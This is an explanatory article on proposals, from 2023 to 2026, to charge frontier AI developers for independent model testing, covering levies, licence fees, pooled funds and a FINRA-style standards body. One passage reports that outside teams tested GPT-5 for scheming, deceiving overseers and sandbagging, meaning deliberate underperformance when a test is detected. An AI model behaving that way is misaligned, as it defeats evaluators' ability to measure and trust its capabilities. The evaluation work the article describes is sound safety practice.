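# Proposals to Charge Frontier AI Developers for Independent Testing, 2023–2026

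## What a testing levy is and why it was proposed

A testing levy is a compulsory charge, imposed by a general rule, on companies that build the most capable AI models, to pay for outsiders to test those models. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. An evaluator is whoever examines a model or its developer's safety practices. In many versions, the charges go into a pooled fund so that no company directly pays its own evaluator. A public agency or a separate fund administrator then decides who tests what.

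*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) pointed out that third-party audits of AI systems would cost money, which would have to come from the audited company, the industry's large firms, or taxpayers. It left the choice open and recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund such audits. Since 2023, think tanks, academics, AI executives and legislators have proposed answers, many of which would charge the developers.

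### What evaluators do

Evaluators try to find out what a model can do, including things its developer would not want it to be able to do, and whether its safeguards work. The simplest method is to question the model as an ordinary user would. Many earlier evaluations worked this way, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Models that write software and operate computers on their own need longer tests. METR, a nonprofit that studies such systems, has measured what they can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research unaided.

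OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a fuller account of outside testing. Before GPT-5 was released, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone over long stretches, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. The biology and cybersecurity teams tested versions with and without the safety measures, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request. Several teams also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. They looked for scheming and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that detects a test.

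Some experiments are too large for outsiders to run. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it, asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and changed the procedure in response to their comments. Other evaluators work mostly from documents. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material that Anthropic had shared. METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

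Independent testing depends on the unreleased model, logs and internal documents, all of which the developer holds. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that because frontier companies guard this information, they largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Their paper, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, is about the licensed private evaluators that several recent US bills and laws provide for.

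### Who does the testing now, and who pays

Developers test their own models first. OpenAI does so under its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and treats outside evaluations as a supplement. It offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, generally charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it asks clients to pay fair market value, refuses any fee contingent on the outcome, and takes staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo reasons that evaluation should grow into an established industry whose members earn a proper living. It presents client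 payment as the arrangement for now, until the field reaches a point where other mechanisms look promising.

METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. However, it uses large quantities of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, so developers still cover part of the cost in kind. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and maintains difficult test sets, also relies mainly on donors.

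Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test frontier models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI describes how a CAISI team of cybersecurity and AI-agent specialists looked for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI cannot require developers to submit models for testing, so it relies on voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 these agreements covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

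### The argument for charging developers

The case for a levy starts from the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Kalkar and colleagues compare such evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, instead cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there.

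Evaluators have adopted rules against the crudest versions of both problems. Apollo takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, which partly addresses the Andersen case. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers not own or govern the evaluators they give access to, have no other significant business with them, and never tie a reward to the findings. These conditions still allow an ordinary evaluation fee and the prospect of another the next year, which is the concern behind the rating-agency comparison.

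It is harder to say how strongly such incentives affect AI evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that these incentives bias auditors' findings towards management's view. It is reasonable to infer that AI testers would respond similarly, though the two fields differ considerably. For example, auditors follow long-settled standards, while AI evaluators are still developing their methods, which probably gives them more room to interpret results leniently.

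Donations would remove the fee, but Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that fundraising limits the organisation's recruiting to some degree, given the soaring pay that AI companies offer to the same people. "Insufficient" no longer fits every case, as Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. "Unpredictable" is still the more accurate description, since earlier payments from the same source include one of $8.5 million and one of $70,000. An organisation that depends on a single large donor also has to worry about that donor, even if it has no clients.

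Not everyone accepts that donated money is independent of the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have close ties to AI companies through their donors and through staff who move between the two. Such ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding, but they do show why evaluators keep revising their rules. METR, for example, was once open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but now refuses any donation made by or at the direction of a frontier company's employees.

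Taxpayers could pay instead, as they already do for CAISI and UK AISI. The objection is mostly about fairness. Developers create the risk and take the profit, so Kalkar and colleagues would have them pay for the testing. They add an economic argument from the legal scholar Steven Shavell that those who run a risky activity know more about its dangers than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Compulsory payment addresses the underspending but does less to close the knowledge gap, since a company can pay in full and still withhold its records.

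Hatheway disagrees about where the money should come from. She would fund a network of independent institutes from government and philanthropy, partly by redirecting existing technology subsidies, arguing that a variety of funders dilutes the influence of each. Someone who regards model testing as a public service, like weather forecasting, can accept the points above about captive evaluators and scarce grants and still prefer general taxation. The levy appeals to those who also believe that whoever creates a risk should pay for testing it.

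### Paying, choosing and controlling access

Discussions of independence often treat three decisions as one: who pays for an evaluation, who chooses the evaluator, and who controls what the evaluator may see. Currently, who pays varies much more than who makes the other two decisions.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own testing | Developer | Developer | Developer |
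| Hired evaluator, such as Apollo | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Donor-funded evaluator, such as METR | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Developer, by invitation | Developer |
| Government institute, such as CAISI | Taxpayers | Both sides, by voluntary agreement | Developer, within that agreement |

Not charging a developer does not by itself make an assessor independent, and an announcement by OpenAI in November 2026 is a small example. The company named four outside assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said each would receive the internal resources its evaluation needed, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Apollo generally charges for its work and METR takes no fee for risk assessments, but OpenAI selected both and negotiated the terms with both. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent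 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and that it picks the staff Apollo can speak to. METR gets whatever access the two sides agree on, for a study that OpenAI called less expansive than the one METR had outlined in October.

Replacing OpenAI's money with a donor's therefore doesn't change who chooses the evaluator or who controls access, and it may leave much of the conflict of interest in place. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional evaluator who worries that he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing. An unpaid evaluator can have that worry as easily as a paid one, because the developer limits access. If developers still choose their evaluators under a levy, the new source of funds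 removes only part of the reason to be lenient.

Who chooses the reviewer can also vary while the payer stays the same. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" to review a regulated firm. The firm pays for the review, but Kalkar and colleagues note that sometimes the regulator appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does.

### What counts as a full levy

A full levy proposal has three parts:

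- **A compulsory charge.** A company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a report.
- **A payer class fixed by rule.** The law or regulation says which companies owe the money, for instance all those above a certain level of computing power, revenue or spending, and nobody negotiates the charge test by test.
- **A public or neutral commissioning body.** An agency, or a fund administrator that the developers do not control, decides that a test will take place and who will carry it out.

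A scheme could have all three parts and still give its evaluators access only to the public version of the product, so inspection powers need to be examined separately.

Several measures resemble a levy but have only some of these parts. In a voluntary pool, such as the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, companies contribute to a common fund that selects and pays the evaluators. Developers therefore don't choose their own evaluators, but they can leave the pool. A registration fee is compulsory for a defined class, which may be developers or evaluators, but it funds only the register, not testing. A mandatory audit requires the developer to pay for testing, but the developer still selects the auditor and agrees the price, so the rating-agency problem remains.

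A government sets a cost-recovery fee so that the total collected covers the cost of a stated public task. Such a fee counts as a full testing levy only if that task is testing.

Supporters of a levy look to three American models:

- **Drug user fees.** Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, pharmaceutical companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trial results.
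- **The audit regulator's support fee.** Public companies and broker-dealers must pay an "accounting support fee" to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies.
- **FINRA.** The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private body that examines brokerage firms and lives largely on fees and other charges to those same firms.

All three show that an industry can be required to fund its own supervision, but they offer less guidance on the choice of evaluator. Drug companies still run the trials whose results the agency reviews, and public companies still hire their own auditors, who are overseen by a board that the companies' fees support.

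## Proposals for fees paid to a public testing body

In the most direct form of levy, a government body tests the models or orders others to test them, and developers pay some or all of the cost. Think tanks and advocacy groups have proposed versions of this since late 2023, mostly by analogy with the agencies that regulate medicines and aircraft. They usually describe the agency's powers at length and its funding in a sentence or two. They often make clear that developers should pay something, but not how much or for which tests.

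### The drug regulator as a model

An early example is *Safe before sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI. The paper examines what regulators of foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drawing on a literature review and conversations with 20 experts, it concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel, with risks that may be just as severe.

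The central proposal would require developers to get a regulator's approval before putting a model on the market. A developer would notify the regulator of a large training run, document the model and its training data, and submit the model to outside audits. It would then give the regulator the whole file for a decision. Some models might first go to a small group of users under supervision, much as a new drug goes through trials. The developer would bear the burden of showing that the model was safe.

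In their general principles, Stein and Dunlop call for "mandatory industry fees" to keep regulators and external evaluators independent, and for a budget that lets the regulator contract third parties. They are more cautious in a later recommendation, where they say that an AI regulator needs funding comparable to that of regulators in nuclear power, aviation or medicine, and that developers "over a certain threshold" may provide part of it. The recommendation does not specify the threshold or the developers' share.

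Under this scheme, a developer would pay a fee to support the regulator and any evaluators the regulator hired. The developer would also pay to produce the evidence for its application, and Stein and Dunlop accept that it may use third parties for that work. Evaluators hired by the regulator have little reason to please the developer, but those hired by the developer still have the conflict of interest described in the previous section. The main protection is that a public official reviews their results.

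In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries including aviation, telecommunications, finance and medical software. They divided an audit into three steps: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tend to do more of this work where the information is sensitive, the company's claims are expensive to check, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess only the auditors.

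Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in tests that need access to a model's internal workings, because these resemble the aviation case. Private firms could audit a company's governance and security and run tests that only query the model from outside. Stein and colleagues say regulators should pay for both government AI institutes and external auditors through "a mix of public budget and industry fees", so developers' money could reach private evaluators as well as public ones.

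Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, which gives some idea of what a fee would have to fund. They call the estimate a rough first approximation.

The nine cases support this division of labour better than they support the fee. The researchers recorded who audits in each industry but did not directly measure whether the audits work, so the comparison cannot show that fee-funded testing works better or worse than tax-funded testing. Stein co-wrote both papers, so their agreement about industry fees is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

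### Fees for permits and licences

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington research and advocacy group, drafted a model bill, which is text that an outside group writes in the hope that legislators will adopt it. CAIP's *Release* (2024) announced the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, on 9 April. It would have created a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to issue permits for the most worrying systems.

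*RTFB*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the bill section by section. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for their hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. They would have to reapply after any substantial change. A panel of three randomly chosen agency judges would assess each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The agency could also demand third-party evaluations and audits as a precaution.

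The bill provides for an application fee but does not set the amount. Research and open-source projects would be exempt, as would specialised systems on a fast track, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection. Small businesses would receive support. The fee resembles a levy in some ways, since every non-exempt developer that needs a permit would have to pay it. It would be a testing levy if the money paid for the technical evaluators who assist the panels, but it might only cover the handling of applications.

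Mowshowitz strongly supports permits, but writes that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. That view is reasonable for an administrative charge, but much harder to reconcile with a levy that has to fund expert testing, because only a few companies build frontier systems and somebody must employ the experts. A supporter of the levy could answer that a fee that could ruin a small laboratory may be minor for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so the levy could exempt small applicants and still charge the largest developers a substantial amount.

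The open-source exemption is harder to defend on the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for testing it. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, cited the exemption in reply to a critic who had said the bill would burden open-source projects. But Mowshowitz argues that a high-concern model with openly available weights would fail most of the bill's safety criteria for deployment, since its developer cannot control who uses it or stop users from removing its safeguards. The developers of some of the riskiest models could therefore pay nothing. The exemption makes more sense as help for projects with little revenue, although large companies release open models too.

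CAIP later revised its approach. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) describes a new bill that would make permits depend on independent private audits. If developers hired the auditors themselves, much of the cost of testing would move from the agency's budget to private contracts. Developers would then pay their own examiners, as they do today, but they would also need a federal permit.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, proposed another licensing system in 2025. In the American version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, would leave the Commerce Department and become an independent regulator. It would issue three kinds of licence:

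- **Training.** Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs.
- **Computing.** Cloud providers and data centres would need one if their capacity exceeded 10^17 such operations per second.
- **Applications.** Companies would need one to build an application on a licensed model.

ControlAI writes that the regulator "could be funded through fees from those regulated by it", and links to the FDA's page on generic-drug user fees. It argues for copying that programme because fees would align incentives and ensure prompt regulatory action. Promptness is the usual argument for drug user fees, since the money pays for more reviewers and companies get decisions sooner. It may also appeal to AI developers, as a slow licence could delay a model's release.

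If everyone under regulation pays, the charge would reach well beyond frontier developers. A data-centre operator or a company with a single application could pay to test models it did not train. ControlAI does not explain how it would divide the cost, and it names no amount or separate fund. The fees would also support the whole agency, which would set standards, assess threats, enforce bans and review applications. Unless a rule reserved some of the money for testing, the regulator could collect a large sum from developers and still test very little.

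### Mandatory testing in the 2026 frameworks

By 2026 the debate had moved from general analogies to detailed plans for federal legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published one such plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It would have the government examine every covered developer from the start. The rules would cover any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI expects only a handful of companies to qualify.

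One group of federal examiners would test models against federal standards and against the danger thresholds in the developer's own safety framework. Another would inspect the company's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest American banks. ARI wants both because each can catch what the other misses. For example, examiners testing a model can find that it crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while inspectors can discover that nobody at the company ran the test.

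In the first phase of its plan, ARI asks for "dedicated funding" for this work but does not specify a source. Congress could provide the money from general taxation or from a levy on the developers.

Developers would start paying later, if a market develops for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private evaluators. The government would decide, one risk area at a time, whether enough qualified IVOs existed. Once there were enough, the government and an IVO chosen by the developer would both examine the developer. In a final phase, two IVOs, one of them assigned by the government, would do most of this work. The government would still conduct some examinations itself, and it alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

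Developers would pay for the IVOs' work through a fund that the regulator administers. This prevents a company from paying its examiner directly, but its wider effect depends on who sets the price, which ARI does not specify. If the developer and the IVO negotiated the fee, the fund would only pass along a private payment. If the regulator fixed the fee by rule, a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with a higher fee. It could still reward one with repeat business, since it would choose one of its two IVOs even in the final phase.

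OpenAI published a framework for federal legislation in June 2026. Eight days later, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework with an accompanying essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies support some form of compulsory testing or review, but that does not by itself commit them to paying for it. A government could require a test and fund it from taxes, charge the developer, or charge the whole industry.

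In its *Markup* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, finds that the most developed part of OpenAI's framework is preemption, which would stop states from applying their own rules. It criticises the framework for giving much less detail on how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set the thresholds and which institutions would assess the models. It adds that policymakers would have to do much of the work of building these.

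These gaps would make it hard to set a fee even if everyone agreed that developers should pay. Nobody can calculate a cost-recovery fee without knowing which tests a model must undergo and who will run them. A legislature could set a provisional fee and adjust it later, but the initial amount would be a guess.

Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Stein and colleagues also use aviation as their example of a public body that is heavily involved in every step of an audit. A close copy would need a large expert staff, which is an argument for reliable funding, though the analogy does not show where the money should come from.

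### Europe and Britain

The European Commission already has one of the powers that these American plans would create. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, lets it evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf.

The power to commission a test is separate from the power to charge for it. EU law has a precedent for charging. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission collects an annual fee from the largest platforms and search engines to cover the cost of supervising them. A similar charge on AI providers would meet at least the first two parts of the definition of a full levy.

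Lawmakers would have to adapt the platform fee, however, because it falls on services with very large numbers of European users, and the number of users is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. ARI points out that a model can reach dangerous capabilities while its developer is still using it only internally. A charge based on users would miss such a model. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much of the money should go to evaluations, because supervision includes much other work.

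In the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendation, Stein and Dunlop compared a future AI regulator with two British agencies. The Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had around £90 million and 700 staff. Stein and Dunlop argued that an EU agency for AI should have far more than either, since the EU is more than six times the size of the UK. Because of the expense, they suggested that large developers might contribute.

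The British edition of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning UK AISI into a statutory regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It notes that the government had already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. It has the same three licences as the American edition, with the same computing thresholds, but omits the sentence about fees.

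The British brief therefore contains no levy. A statutory UK AISI could continue to be funded by taxes, or Parliament could give it power to charge developers. The skilled-person reviews described in the previous section are a partial precedent for charging, although each firm pays only for its own review.

### The risk of depending on fees

The main objection to all these proposals is that an agency funded by fees may come to serve the companies that pay them. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry's power, studied the FDA and warned in January that a regulator's funding model can leave it "beholden to industry motives", even if nobody intends this. In August, the institute wrote of "real ethical concerns" about relying on corporate fees for testing and evaluation. It also raised a concern about the revolving door of staff moving between regulators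 and the companies they oversee.

AI Now objects to how the FDA is funded, but it argues that even the documentation the agency requires from drug companies would greatly improve on the current lack of accountability in AI. A government could copy the FDA's powers without copying its fees.

A compulsory levy stops a single company from influencing an agency by withholding its fees, but the industry as a whole can still lobby legislators to reduce the levy or attach conditions to it. In the United States, the fees that drug companies pay the FDA come up for renewal every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand. This gives companies a regular opportunity to press for faster reviews.

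An agency that earned a fee for each permit application, as in CAIP's 2024 bill, would lose income if companies stopped applying, so it might hesitate to make the process too demanding. Dividing a fixed budget among all covered developers would avoid this problem.

A testing agency would also have few frontier AI companies to charge. If five companies paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the agency's fee income. If one closed or moved abroad, the agency would have to cut its work or raise the charge on the other four by a quarter. Officials would know this when considering a decision that might seriously damage one of the companies. Drug regulators face less of this pressure because they collect fees from a much larger industry.

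Stein and Dunlop present industry fees as a way to protect a regulator's independence. They worry that a poorly funded regulator has to rely on the companies it oversees for expertise. They regard overreliance on industry as one of the FDA's weaknesses, especially in new fields where companies hold most of the knowledge. To counter it, they would build up a body of independent academic and government experts and give the public a role in approvals. They are probably right that an agency without its own experts will struggle to challenge a developer. But this is an argument for a large budget, which taxes could also supply. They set aside the political economy of the FDA, so they do not test whether drug companies' fees have influenced the agency.

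A more direct answer is to combine fees with public money, as both Stein papers suggest. The agency could then continue some of its work if the industry succeeded in cutting the fee. How much this protects the agency depends on the ratio, which neither recommendation specifies. An agency that drew 90% of its budget from developers would be nearly as exposed as one that drew all of it.

CAIP and ControlAI rely more on rules about the people in charge. According to Mowshowitz, CAIP's bill would bar people from senior posts if they owned AI-related stocks or had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. Senior officials could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz also worries about the revolving door, but thinks these limits may be too harsh. ControlAI proposes a commission whose members would serve staggered terms and be split almost equally between the political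 parties. These rules make it harder for a company to win over individual officials, but the agency would still depend on the industry's money.

ARI offers the most detailed safeguards, although most of them apply to private evaluators. It would cap the share of an IVO's revenue that comes from any one developer and adjust the cap to the size of the market. The adjustment is necessary because an IVO with five equal clients and no other income could not meet a cap below 20 percent. Both IVOs and government examination teams would rotate between developers and face restrictions on moving to or from the companies they examine. A marked difference between two examinations of the same developer would prompt a review, which gives a lenient examiner some reason to fear exposure.

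These measures would do less to protect the regulator's budget. ARI has not said that developers would fund the government examiners, so it does not need to explain how the examiners would stay independent of them. If Congress adopted the blueprint and used a levy to raise the blueprint's "dedicated funding", it would have to add protections for the agency, such as a guaranteed public contribution or a fee that did not depend on frequent renewal.

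## Pooled funds and industry-funded standards bodies

Some proposals would have a separate organisation, rather than a government agency, collect money from the companies and spend it on testing. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund of this kind in July 2025, with voluntary contributions. A year later Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that the industry would pay for and the US government would oversee. In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues proposed a pooled fund that companies would be legally required to pay into.

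### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie begin with a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection organisations that now check vehicles and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to do something similar before a disaster happens.

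Their AI Assessment Fund would rely on voluntary contributions. Each company would give a small share of its investment in general-purpose AI (they suggest 0.05% of related capital expenditure), so the fund would grow as the industry spent more. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would hold the money, decide which evaluators qualify, and select and pay them. Evaluators would therefore bill the non-profit and have no commercial contract with the companies whose models they tested.

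The first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023 to promote safety research and better evaluations, according to their joint announcement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Forum could expand its AI Safety Fund. The four companies launched that fund with $10 million, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in PulseAugur's *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*.

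The AI Safety Fund is a modest precedent. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate, a single large developer would contribute at least about $10 million. The existing fund also supports general safety research, which is different from buying an assessment of a particular model.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund independently at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cite this as a precedent for the administrator they propose. They say the fund "initially" adopted this model, which implies that the arrangement had changed by mid-2025. No law required the fund to keep an outside administrator. The AI Assessment Fund would also be free to drop its administrator, unless its founders wrote the requirement into its constitution and made it hard to amend.

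A larger weakness is that companies can leave. Unless it has signed a binding contract, a developer that expects a damaging report or wants to save money can stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions against companies that retaliate against evaluators who report interference. But a voluntary body's heaviest penalty is usually expulsion, which would also end the company's contributions. Some developers might never join. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum in July 2026.

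Contributors could make leaving less damaging by committing money in advance. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put the money in an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end one. If AI developers did the same, a fund could finish its work after a contributor quit. However, the Oversight Board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so this arrangement mainly delays the loss of funding.

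Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually give companies a reason to stay in the fund by charging much lower premiums to those that undergo credible assessments. They acknowledge that this will be difficult because AI could cause systemic, global harm, whereas the risks that insurers cover in the car industry are more local. They also think it would require strong liability laws, so that developers had more to lose. The boiler association combined inspection with insurance from the start, but an AI fund would probably have to begin without the incentive of lower premiums. Legislators would have to pass the liability laws, and they could instead make contributions to the fund compulsory.

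Competitors that pool money also have to consider antitrust law. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He was concerned that coordination could entrench the companies already at the frontier. A fund that only buys assessments is probably less exposed to this objection than a body that sets industry-wide standards, because it requires less agreement between rivals.

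### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, proposes that the United States establish a body to develop tests for frontier models and assess them before release. He would model the body on FINRA, the fee-funded brokerage regulator, which falls under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

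Hassabis says funding would need to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry". The body would need it to attract world-class technical staff and buy computing power for large-scale testing. He doesn't propose a formula for the contributions or say what would happen to a company that refused to pay.

Under Hassabis's plan, it is unclear whether developers would be legally required to pay, particularly at the start. They would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, the government could require models to pass them before deployment in the American market. Developers would then have little choice but to pay whatever the standards body charged for the assessment. The plan could therefore begin with voluntary contributions and end with something close to a levy. FINRA can already compel payment in this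 way, because a brokerage generally has to be a member to do business with the public.

Unlike the AI Assessment Fund, which would pay outside evaluators, the standards body would employ its own testers and spend much of its money on salaries and computing. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Hassabis also suggests that the body could encourage independent auditors to help with assessments, but he does not say who would pay them.

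The body would also decide which companies count as frontier developers. It would set threshold scores on a series of benchmarks and update them as models improved. Any organisation whose model reached them would qualify. Models below the thresholds, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the qualifying companies had to pay, the body would be deciding who funds it, which is a good reason to have an outside regulator approve the thresholds.

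It is unclear how an American body would collect money from Chinese developers. TechCentral points out that Hassabis wants to cover frontier models from every country but does not explain how to make Chinese companies submit theirs. A compulsory test would give the body some leverage over companies that want American customers, but much less over a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

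### Who supported it, and the risk of capture

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the plan attracted unusually broad support within a week. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed it, as did the heads of the technology companies Block and Box. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei agreed that a body should test models but wanted it to be a federal agency with the power to block them.

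The endorsements did not commit anyone to a particular payment. A chief executive can easily welcome a framework that has no fee schedule, especially one that starts with voluntary testing. The endorsements show that large developers would accept some kind of industry-funded body, but give little indication of how much they would pay or whether they would continue after an unfavourable result.

As with a fee-funded agency, the main worry is capture by the companies that pay. Kahn describes several such complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low, and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, examined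 FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year, FINRA labelled no firms, although SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

These complaints suggest that FINRA can be lenient, but they do not show that its funding is the reason. Tax-funded regulators can be lenient too, and a regulator may need time to start using a new power. Still, the proposed AI body would be more vulnerable than FINRA to pressure from the firms that fund it, because FINRA has thousands of firms to charge. Until testing became compulsory, the AI body would depend on developers' goodwill for both its funding and the models it tests.

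The main protection in Hassabis's proposal is the composition of the board. He told Axios that he envisages a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award in computing (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In his essay, he says only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. An independent majority would prevent the companies from outvoting the other members on whether a model had passed, but it would do less to protect the budget if the developers could reduce their contributions afterwards.

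Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system. But he wanted a clear roadmap to a compulsory one, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis proposes making the tests compulsory if they prove effective and robust, but does not say who would decide whether they had. If a body that depended on the developers' money made that decision, the developers could press it to keep postponing the requirement. A fixed date in law would be safer, though legislators might then have to enforce tests that were not yet reliable.

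### What happened in Washington

Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration before publishing his essay. Within days, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal described a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Funding was one of the unresolved questions.

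There was a legal reason to choose the SEC, which according to Kahn is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But its experience is with securities markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held at the time, so its role in overseeing AI companies was uncertain.

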